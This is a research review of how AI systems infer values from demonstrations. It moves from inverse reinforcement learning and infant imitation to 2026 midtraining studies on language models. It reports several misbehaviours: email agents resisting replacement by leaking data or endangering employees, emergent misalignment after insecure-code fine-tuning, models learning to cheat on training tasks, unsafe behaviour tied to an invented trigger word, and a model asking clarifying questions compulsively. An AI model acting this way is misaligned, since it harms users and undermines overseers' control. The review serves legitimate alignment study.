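An observer's model of how people fall short is bound to be partly wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioral model robust to an error if the reward inferred with it is still close enough to the true one. The weaker of their two standards for "close enough" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. In later work, they give the conditions under which each commonly used behavioral model meets these standards.

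| The observer assumes that the demonstrator | Best policies come out right if | The full ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| is Boltzmann-rational | the likeliest actions in every state are exactly the best ones (Theorem 56) | only the noise level is wrong (Theorem 57) |
| maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | no simple condition is known | only the size of the bonus is wrong (Theorem 59) |
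| always acts optimally | the assumption is exactly true (Theorem 58) | essentially never (Theorem 58) |

By Theorem 56, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still learn a value that the demonstrator fails to act on in a minority of cases, but will infer the opposite preference if the demonstrator usually fails. Suppose the clerk thinks it best overall to mention the cheaper shop, and does so 55 percent of the time. With an assumed noise level of 1, the observer will infer that mentioning it is worth $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2, more to the clerk than silence. This may understate how much the clerk cares, but it has the right sign. If the clerk mentions the shop only 10 percent of the time, the observer will infer that the clerk prefers silence by 2.2, and more records will only make the observer more confident.

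Theorem 57 holds even if the observer is wrong about the noise level by any factor, provided the true level is the same in every situation, but real attention varies. Suppose honesty is worth 1 more than lying in every sale, but the clerk concentrates on expensive coats and not on cheap ones. If the noise level is 0.5 for expensive coats and 1 for cheap ones, the clerk is honest 88 percent of the time about expensive coats and 73 percent about cheap ones. An observer who assumes a level of 1 throughout infers that honesty is worth twice as much when the coat is expensive. Both inferred values have the right sign, but a system that had to trade honesty about one kind of coat against honesty about the other would weigh them wrongly.

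Any mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, or about the discount rate, is worse, because it removes even the weaker guarantee in all but trivial environments (Theorems 62 and 63). This matters because people often neglect a value by putting it off, and the standard models describe that kind of impatience badly.

### A coffee cup and a laptop

Uneven attention causes the same problem in robotics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person wants the coffee kept away from a laptop but can't attend to everything at once. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. After training, the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

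Their model gives the probability of a whole movement $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures feature $i$ of the movement, such as the distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects behavior, so someone who cares about a feature but isn't attending to it ($\beta_i$ near 0) moves the same way as someone who attends to it but doesn't care ($\theta_i$ near 0). This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with $\beta$ as the planner and $\theta$ as the reward. Standard IRL uses a single $\beta$ for all features, so it estimates $\theta_i$ near 0 for a feature the person cares about but isn't attending to.

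The method starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person trying to keep the cup upright will hold it at about the same angle every time, whereas a feature nobody is controlling will vary widely. To decide how much variation is a lot, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do or don't control each feature and then calculate which set of neglected features best explains the actual demonstrations.

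High variation could still reflect either neglect or indifference. To rule out features that nobody would care about, Merker and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.2, judge whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to cause a clearly undesirable outcome. The robot then asks about the remaining neglected features, for instance by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on them. The final calculation uses a low $\beta$ for the neglected feature and a high $\beta$ for the other features in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones.

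In simulation, the demonstrators ignored one or two of four features in their first ten demonstrations and then gave up to five more. When they ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about features at random, and nearly as well as a version that was given the missing feature in advance. Ignoring the cup's height above the table did little harm, because movements that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

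Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the quality of the robot's choices changed, on a scale with a range of 1. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

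This evidence is weaker than it looks because only the condition that named the feature used the special weighting. Without the weighting, the same demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017, and when the researchers applied it to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. So most of the gain came from the assumption about what people had been paying attention to, which naming the feature justified.

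The demonstrations did change, but not always helpfully. With an explanation, the average distance from the laptop was almost the same as without guidance, but the variation between people more than doubled. Some participants thought they were meant to show the robot a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could.

The participants were also told at the start to keep the mug upright, low, and away from electronics and people, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore tested whether people can demonstrate a known value on request, not whether a robot can discover one. Asking for a demonstration is also better suited to people who failed to show a value because they were inattentive than to people who were afraid to show it. A clerk asked to show how to treat a customer who could pay less next door may well mention the other shop,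 but perhaps not while the manager is watching.

### What infants make of failure

Very young children seem to infer what people are trying to do, even when those people fail. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to use toys, such as by pulling a dumbbell apart or hanging a loop on a prong. When the children got the toys, they completed the acts about as often as children who had watched successful demonstrations. In a second experiment, children who watched mechanical pincers pull at the dumbbell and slip off were less likely to pull it apart than children who watched a person do the same. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age attribute goals to people but not to objects.

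Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated the experiment in 1999 and got the same result at 18 months, but 12-month-olds rarely completed the failed acts. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, proposed that the toys themselves might prompt infants to complete the acts. A loop that repeatedly falls just short of a prong draws attention to both and suggests what they are for, whatever the adult intended.

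To test whether the toys alone could prompt these acts, one experiment showed 19-month-olds the toys before and after an adult handled them, but the adult's movements were hidden behind a screen. In a second experiment, children saw the relevant parts placed close together but no attempt to combine them. Over the full 20 seconds with each toy, both groups completed as many acts as children who saw failed attempts or full demonstrations. The full demonstration had an advantage only in the children's first actions. The result with the pincers is harder to explain by the toys alone, because the pincers moved the dumbbell as the adult had, though a strange machine may also have distracted the children. The experiments leave open how much the children inferred from the adult and how much from the toys.

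If the children did infer a goal, the adult's behavior gave them plenty of evidence for it. Someone who didn't want the loop on the prong would not have aimed at it three times, so the adult displayed the goal without achieving it. The silent clerk, by contrast, never makes an attempt. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* describes an experiment in which the attempt was even more obvious. Seventy infants aged 16 months saw a toy car out of reach and a rake that could retrieve it. For one group, the experimenter first stretched toward the car and said "I can't get it". According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants learned to use the rake more often after this than after a plain demonstration.

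Infants also seem to consider what else a person could have done. In 2002, Gergely and colleagues had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. Later, 69 percent of the infants used their own foreheads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 percent did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The usual interpretation, called rational imitation, is that the infants assumed a person with free hands must have a reason for using her head. A later experiment found the same pattern in 12-month-olds, using a barrier to force the adult's choice. Other researchers have suggested that the blanket simply distracted the infants.

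*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar comparison to learn from a few demonstrations. A planner generates other ways to reach a proposed goal, and the method compares the demonstrated plan with them, on the principle that a plan is informative only relative to the alternatives. By this reasoning, the clerk's silence would be weak evidence of indifference if speaking up meant losing the job.

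Assuming that people act for good reasons can also mislead a learner. In a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult open a puzzle box with a series of actions, some of them pointless. The children copied the pointless actions even when the box was transparent and they could see the actions had no effect. Chimpanzees with the transparent box skipped them. Psychologists call the children's behavior over-imitation. It may be sensible for a child surrounded by customs that nobody explains, but a learner that did the same would treat the clerk's silence as part of how to sell coats.

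### A language model's guess about intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to guess what a person was trying to do. The model receives pairs of movements from the same scene, each consisting of the person's demonstration and a movement the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path. It then writes a sentence that explains the difference. From demonstrations that keep coffee away from a laptop, it should produce something like "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" instead of a rule about only coffee and laptops.

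The robot learns a reward from the demonstrations by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and never changes it. When new objects appear, the language model uses the inferred intent to match each one to an object from training or to dismiss it as irrelevant. If someone packed a paintbrush and the inferred intent is "pack art supplies", modeling clay counts as a paintbrush and a toothbrush doesn't.

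Fin Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the resulting reward picked the movement a simulated person preferred. GIFT did 20 percent better than the next best method on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7 percent better on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods included matching objects by their appearance or by the wording of their descriptions.

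Another comparison used the same language model to match the objects but withheld the inferred intent. This version did worse, largely because it classified relevant objects as irrelevant. The demonstrations therefore helped identify which of several sensible purposes this person had, which the language model's general knowledge did not reveal. But the researchers warn that the model's guesses about intent vary unpredictably in how general they are. A paintbrush in a bag fits "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes modeling clay.

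GIFT takes a value shown in the demonstrations and applies it to objects they don't include. The demonstrations provide much less evidence for this when the demonstrator neglected the value. If the demonstrator's cup had passed the laptop at the same distances as the shortest path did, the contrast between the two movements would give the language model no reason to mention electronics. Merker and colleagues' method can address that case because it starts with a list of features that probably matter and asks the demonstrator about the neglected ones. For the silent clerk, someone would first have to put "tells customers about cheaper shops" on the list.

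## How earlier training decides what identical demonstrations teach

If demonstrations don't display a value, a developer can try to teach it to the language model earlier. One method is midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on demonstrations. Demonstrations that fit two values equally well don't change the odds between them, so earlier documents that do should decide which value the model ends up with. Several groups tested this in 2026.

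### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The clearest example comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which used chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The assistant might have these preferences because it favors things that are cheap and easy to get, because it favors things associated with America, or because it just likes certain cheeses. Its answers would be the same in each case, so the transcripts display neither a concern for affordability nor a liking for America.

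Li and colleagues midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic documents about how the assistant should behave. One copy's documents said the assistant had its cheese preferences because it valued affordability, while the other's said it had them because it liked American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas the transcripts never covered, including art, transportation and fashion. The copy with the America documents took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the transcripts were identical, the documents must account for the difference.

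They might have done so without the cheese transcripts, because training on text about preferring American things could make a model more pro-American. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on the documents and general instruction data but not the cheese transcripts. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts.

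Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test that uses all four combinations. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, they look for

$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{cheese only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0,$$

which holds when the cheese transcripts do more for a midtrained model than for an ordinary one. Suppose the documents link a taste for cream cheese with a taste for cheap things, so that the transcripts then raise the chance of favoring cheap things from 50 to 80 percent, while doing nothing for a model without the documents. The sum is 80 − 50 − 50 + 50, or 30. If the documents instead raise that chance to 80 percent whatever comes afterwards, the sum is 80 − 50 − 80 + 50, or 0.

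Baines and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight models, for both values. Of the twelve sums, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama had a sum of 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability. The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used only one training run per condition. The results suggest that documents often shift a model's values directly, and that getting a particular demonstration to call up a particular value is less dependable.

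In the ordinary sense of "alone", demonstrations are the only signal during fine-tuning. Both copies of Llama in the cheese experiment were fine-tuned this way, yet they ended up with different values, so whether demonstrations alone instill a value depends on the earlier training. If "alone" is read strictly, to rule out any earlier training, the experiment is not evidence that demonstrations can supply a missing value, because the documents supplied it.

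### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a more serious problem. In tests by other researchers, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The midtraining documents explained why an AI system should not act this way. They covered how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means, and they drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The demonstrations were short, single question-and-answer conversations that followed the same principles. None showed an agent with email access giving up its own survival. The test therefore meets both conditions for instilling a value, since the situation is new and acting well requires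 the model to give something up.

Midtraining followed by demonstrations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. The comparison method, which used demonstrations with written reasoning but no midtraining, reached 48 and 14 percent. Neither midtraining nor demonstrations alone came close to the combined result.

Baines and colleagues re-tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and found 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3. The figures for the comparison method were 48 and 14 percent. The large advantage on Qwen2.5 therefore held up in the re-test, but the advantage on Qwen3 may be only a few percentage points.

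Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while holding the midtraining documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. When trained on the largest number of demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 behaved almost perfectly on this test whether or not it had seen the documents.

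The documents' content also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of the principles: one with only five rules, one that added the reasons for each rule, and one that instead added detailed subrules of the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behavior, but they differed more in how often a model misused its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

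### A charter against profit

Baines and colleagues built a larger version of the ambiguity in the clerk's sales records. The model is a clerk who assigns trading runs to crews in an invented world of sea trade. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules don't involve price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the run, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The clerk then gives the run to the qualifying crew that has made the fewest runs that year, using three more rules to break ties.

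In an ambiguous demonstration, both methods pick the same crew. For example, a night worker asks which of five crews should take a run of difficulty 4. Only a crew called Kest is skilled enough, and Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, while the next cheapest is 510. The recorded answer is "Kest", with no explanation.

The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about clerks who follow the charter. Another copy had documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control had unrelated text. The researchers then trained all three on 8,192 demonstrations. In some versions, every demonstration was ambiguous. In others, 164 of them (2 percent) were replaced with cases where following the charter and maximizing profit required different crews. The table shows how often each model picked the charter's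 crew when tested on such conflicts.

| Midtraining documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the demonstrations were ambiguous, midtraining decided the outcome, as in the cheese experiment. The charter model also kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised that crew's price. The effect was weaker in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and absent in one with 4 billion.

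Replacing 2 percent of the demonstrations changed this drastically. Baines and colleagues present it as a sign that midtraining is brittle, and for a developer it is, because a few careless examples among thousands could undo the documents' effect. Training on a billion tokens instead of 190 million only raised the 13 percent to 17. But the 164 replacements displayed a preference for profit in every recorded conflict, and a learner that weighs evidence should count that heavily, as with the clerk's few honest answers about leaking coats. If the midtrained model made an error, it was to learn what the demonstrators did when the two motives conflicted. So the result shows a limit on how far midtraining can protect against bad demonstrations, but it doesn't count against the claim that earlier training settles what the demonstrations leave open.

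Bad examples affected the email agents less. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with ones that contradicted the principles, harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent with midtraining, compared with 65 percent without it. Bringing the midtrained model back to its original rate took 20 percent contradictory demonstrations for Qwen2.5 and 80 percent for Qwen3. A likely reason is that the other demonstrations in this experiment openly supported the principles, whereas those in the shipping task supported neither side.

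### Rules that no demonstration shows

A developer's demonstrations may cover most of what a model should do but not all of it. To simulate this, Baines and colleagues switched to demonstrations of always choosing the crew the charter called for over the cheapest one. Five of the charter's rules decided these choices. Two others, the limit of three runs a week and a tie-break in favor of the crew passed over most often that quarter, never did. The midtraining documents described all seven.

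Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. For the two rules that were not demonstrated, midtraining on the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Even then, GLM-4.5-Air broke these rules about half the time and Gemma 3 broke them more often, so neither model learned them reliably.

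Even this gain depended partly on demonstrations. About half of the original documents worked through cases, such as a memo explaining why a crew called Pearltide, with four deferrals, should have received a run ahead of three crews that were otherwise tied with it. Such a case is effectively a demonstration in a different format. For the two missing rules, the researchers replaced these documents with an equal quantity of general discussion. The gains shrank by what they call factors of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained. The replacement documents weren't entirely free of examples either, since the one printed in the paper briefly compares a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one.

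A second experiment, on a 12-billion-parameter model, removed the worked cases for all seven rules and used ambiguous demonstrations again. Midtraining with worked cases had raised the rate at which the model followed the charter from 22 to 65 percent. With general discussion only, the rate reached 37 percent.

This evidence comes closest to showing that a model can learn a value that no demonstration displays, and the effect is small but real. It also makes it less clear what training on demonstrations "alone" means. If the fine-tuning data omit a rule but the earlier documents work through cases of it, the model has still had something to imitate.

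Demonstrations that omit a rule can also weaken it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on solutions that used only four of the rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 percent after 1,024 training examples, while use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent. In a smaller Gemma model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 48 to 9 percent. These rules are notation conventions, not values, but the decline counts against the assumption that earlier learning stays intact when demonstrations omit it.

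### Reward instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning on ambiguous runs also favors neither the charter nor profit, so we might expect earlier training to decide the outcome here too.

Baines and colleagues checked this with a version of Gemma 4. They midtrained the base model and added the resulting parameter changes to the public chat version. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous runs, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 40 percent of the time and the control 20 percent, according to the paper's full results. The main text gives a larger gain of 34 percent. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percent, and all the models leaned slightly toward profit.

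When the models could reason in writing first, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before any reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. In their reasoning, the models often used the charter to narrow the choice of crews, sometimes with phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

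Neither kind of training contained evidence for one motive over the other, yet the two led to different behavior. So the training method, along with the documents, helps settle an ambiguity.

### Stating a value and acting on it

The charter model that began to favor profit after 164 examples did not show this change in conversation. On a quiz about the charter, it scored about the same as the model trained on purely ambiguous demonstrations. The two also expressed a similar preference for rules over profit when asked, for example, whether to give an order to the supplier whose turn it was or to a cheaper one. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have concluded that midtraining had worked.

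Other groups found similar gaps. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* described adapting Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved behavior on most of the tests and often added to the effect of demonstrations. But the team's early midtrained models could list the intended traits without reliably showing them in conversation, and the team needed many weeks to get good results.

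Google DeepMind trained a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using examples in which asking was reasonable. The model began asking all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" equally well.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) offers a possible reason why midtraining works in some cases and fails in others. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can start misbehaving much more widely. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by adding documents to midtraining that presented cheating as acceptable. The models then spoke favorably of cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat. Telling the models during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that midtraining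 can predictably steer later learning when it adds a new association, but does not easily override one the model already has.

That fits the experiments above. Few models will have started with strong associations about why someone prefers cream cheese, and the charter was fictional. Honesty and kindness are different because a pretrained model already connects them with many other things.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether midtraining can make a model apply one lesson from its demonstrations broadly and confine another to a particular context. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely only in a context marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it, in that context, on harmful advice written in distinctive styles such as German or Shakespearean prose. Outside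 that context, the model still tended to use the style, but on tests unlike the training data it behaved badly in 17 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

The method didn't work reliably on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well. As with the cheese, the demonstrations didn't determine which lesson carried over, but the documents were an unreliable way to choose it.

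### What a model reads about AI

All these studies started with models already trained on ordinary text, which includes a lot of writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how that writing affects models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

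The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers drew the other 1,503 scenarios from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

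| Material about AI in training | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AI acts badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AI acts well | 9% | 6% |

These models were trained from scratch, so they come close to meeting the strict reading of "alone", as the models trained on historical text do. But their training data included the good conduct. Each matched scenario had on average about 2,800 documents of each kind, which included the reasons for rejecting the other option. The scenarios without matching documents are a fairer test, though they concern the same general subjects, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

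Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained earlier on the good documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The difference came from their earlier training. The safety examples in the further training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, so the demonstrations contained little about an AI system's own deception or pursuit of power. Because this stage also used answer pairs, it was not quite training on demonstrations "alone" in the ordinary sense.

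Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining was nearly as effective as adding them throughout. After the further training, those models made bad choices 15 and 13 percent of the time, respectively. Less intuitively, the model trained with the bad documents also ended up making fewer bad choices than the one trained with ordinary text. According to a forum post on the same work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, later harmless fine-tuning moved the models part of the way back toward their rates before the further training.

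Choosing between two printed options is a much easier test than working as an email agent. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers tried to find out how far the effect reaches by midtraining a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents. They then trained it in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

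On the two-option scenarios, the good documents still led to better choices than the bad ones, but by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on most tests, and models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither. In tests of AI agents, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making good and bad AI behavior a more prominent subject, whichever behavior they described. If so, the documents did not pass on their characters' values beyond situations like those in the stories. Li and colleagues' success with email agents may be partly due to their demonstrations, which taught the model to act on the principles. OpenAI's later training contained no such examples.

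### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compares two ways of teaching Llama 3.1-8B to consider animal welfare, a value that developers seldom train for. One version of the model trained on about 2,500 institutional reports and similar documents. The documents contained no instruction to care about animals, but presented concern for their welfare as a normal part of competent work and as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop. The other version trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gave compassionate replies.

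The researchers tested both versions on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research ethics, with another language model judging the answers. The version with the documents scored 76.8 percent and the version with the demonstrations scored 40.4 percent. This is weak evidence that descriptions teach a value better than demonstrations do, because the model learned from about 5.1 million tokens in the documents but only 0.19 million in the demonstrations' answers.

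Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The version with the demonstrations gained about 11 points from this unrelated training, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The fall from 76.8 percent is harder to explain that way.

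On the ordinary reading of "alone", this is a reason for caution when demonstrations neither show nor contradict a value. Fine-tuning on them can still weaken the value, much as it weakened the undemonstrated rules of Python 4.

Tice and colleagues' models kept most of their advantage through far more fine-tuning than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. The amount of text may also matter. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of millions of tokens even in their smallest intervention, and none of these experiments varied order and amount separately.

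One effect did last through ordinary fine-tuning. On a separate set of 15 questions, models trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion toward people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned human welfare.

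## How training on one trait changes others

Demonstrations, like the documents about animals, can change traits they never mention. Spillover is a change in one trait caused by training on examples of another, so it can give a model a value that no demonstration displays. The earlier calculation about kindness and honesty shows how this could happen in a learner that already links the two. It takes experiments to find out which traits real models link, and whether those traits went together in the demonstrators.

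### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight questions they selected, and in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

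They also trained a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the code alone can't explain the first model's hostility. The requests were different. In the course version, the user wanted the security hole. In the original, the user asked for working code and got a security hole without warning, which suggests an author who is careless about the user or means them harm. A natural reading is that the model picked up what the code implied about its author and became more like that author in general.

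If so, the demonstrations did display disregard for the user's security, because a programmer who cared about it would have written different code. But no example displayed hostility to humanity, so the hostility must have come from connections the model already made between harming a user and harming people in general.

The control does not prove that the model inferred an intention. A model trained on the course version could have learned only to write the code the user asks for, and learning that should not change its answers about dictators.

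The control also doesn't work in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the course version. Nadaf did find the expected difference with a more sensitive measure, how much the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. In 69 percent of 75 groups of test questions, the step on insecure code shifted the model further toward misaligned answers than the step on the course version did. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the shift that both versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat caused a larger shift than either. In this model, the apparent intent behind the code accounted for only a small part of training's effect.

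### Training on one kind of refusal

Good behavior can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse anything. This model gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 harmful requests.

The researchers wrote four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. One was based on consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Another was based on deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their outcome. The third drew on Aristotle's account of virtue, and the fourth required the model to leave all goals to humans and serve them. For each harmful request, the starting model wrote an answer, and a much larger model, Hermes 3, criticized and rewrote it to fit one of the constitutions. The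 rewritten answers became the demonstrations.

Each model was trained on 500 of these demonstrations and 500 ordinary helpful answers. The harmful requests covered all the usual categories for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow ones. Del Pinal and colleagues screened 700 candidate harassment requests for anything related to chemical or biological harm and removed two. They also screened the requests about illegal acts for misinformation and found none. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the whole test and on the category excluded from each narrow model's training.

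| Constitution | Broad training, whole test | Harassment only, whole test | Harassment only, chemical and biological | Illegal acts only, whole test | Illegal acts only, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Service to humans | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |
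| None (starting model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

Every narrow model improved greatly on the category missing from its data. But models trained only on harassment still gave harmful answers to 32 to 44 percent of the chemical and biological requests, compared with 8 to 14 percent for the broad models. The best constitution depended on the training data. The virtue constitution produced the safest broad model, but the consequentialist constitution produced the safest model among those trained only on harassment.

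The test contains only harmful requests, so it can't fully distinguish a model that cares about harm from one that has learned to refuse anything unpleasant. The helpful half of the training data discourages blanket refusal, but those examples were harmless, so neither they nor the test cover the difficult cases in between.

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether the models had taken on the ethical outlook of their constitutions. They asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". The starting model agreed with 63 percent of the deontological positions and 61 percent of the utilitarian ones. After training on harassment requests under the deontological constitution, those figures were 96 and 35 percent. Under the consequentialist constitution, they were 32 and 84 percent. Training on illegal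 acts moved the models in the same directions, but by less.

The other two constitutions had less clear effects. The starting model already agreed with 93 percent of the statements about virtue, which left little room for an increase. It agreed with 57 percent of the statements about deferring to authority. Among the models trained to serve, that figure rose to 68 and 63 percent in the two narrow ones and fell to 33 percent in the broad one. Agreement fell there mostly because the broad model avoided taking a position, and it openly disagreed with only 5 percent of the statements.

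These outlooks were partly present in the demonstrations. When asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the consequentialist demonstrator refuses because it would do "more harm than good", and the deontological one refuses because every person has "inviolable dignity and rights". The models had therefore read the theory hundreds of times as a reason for refusing. They went beyond imitation only in applying it to general moral statements, and that test measured what they endorsed, which can differ from what they would do.

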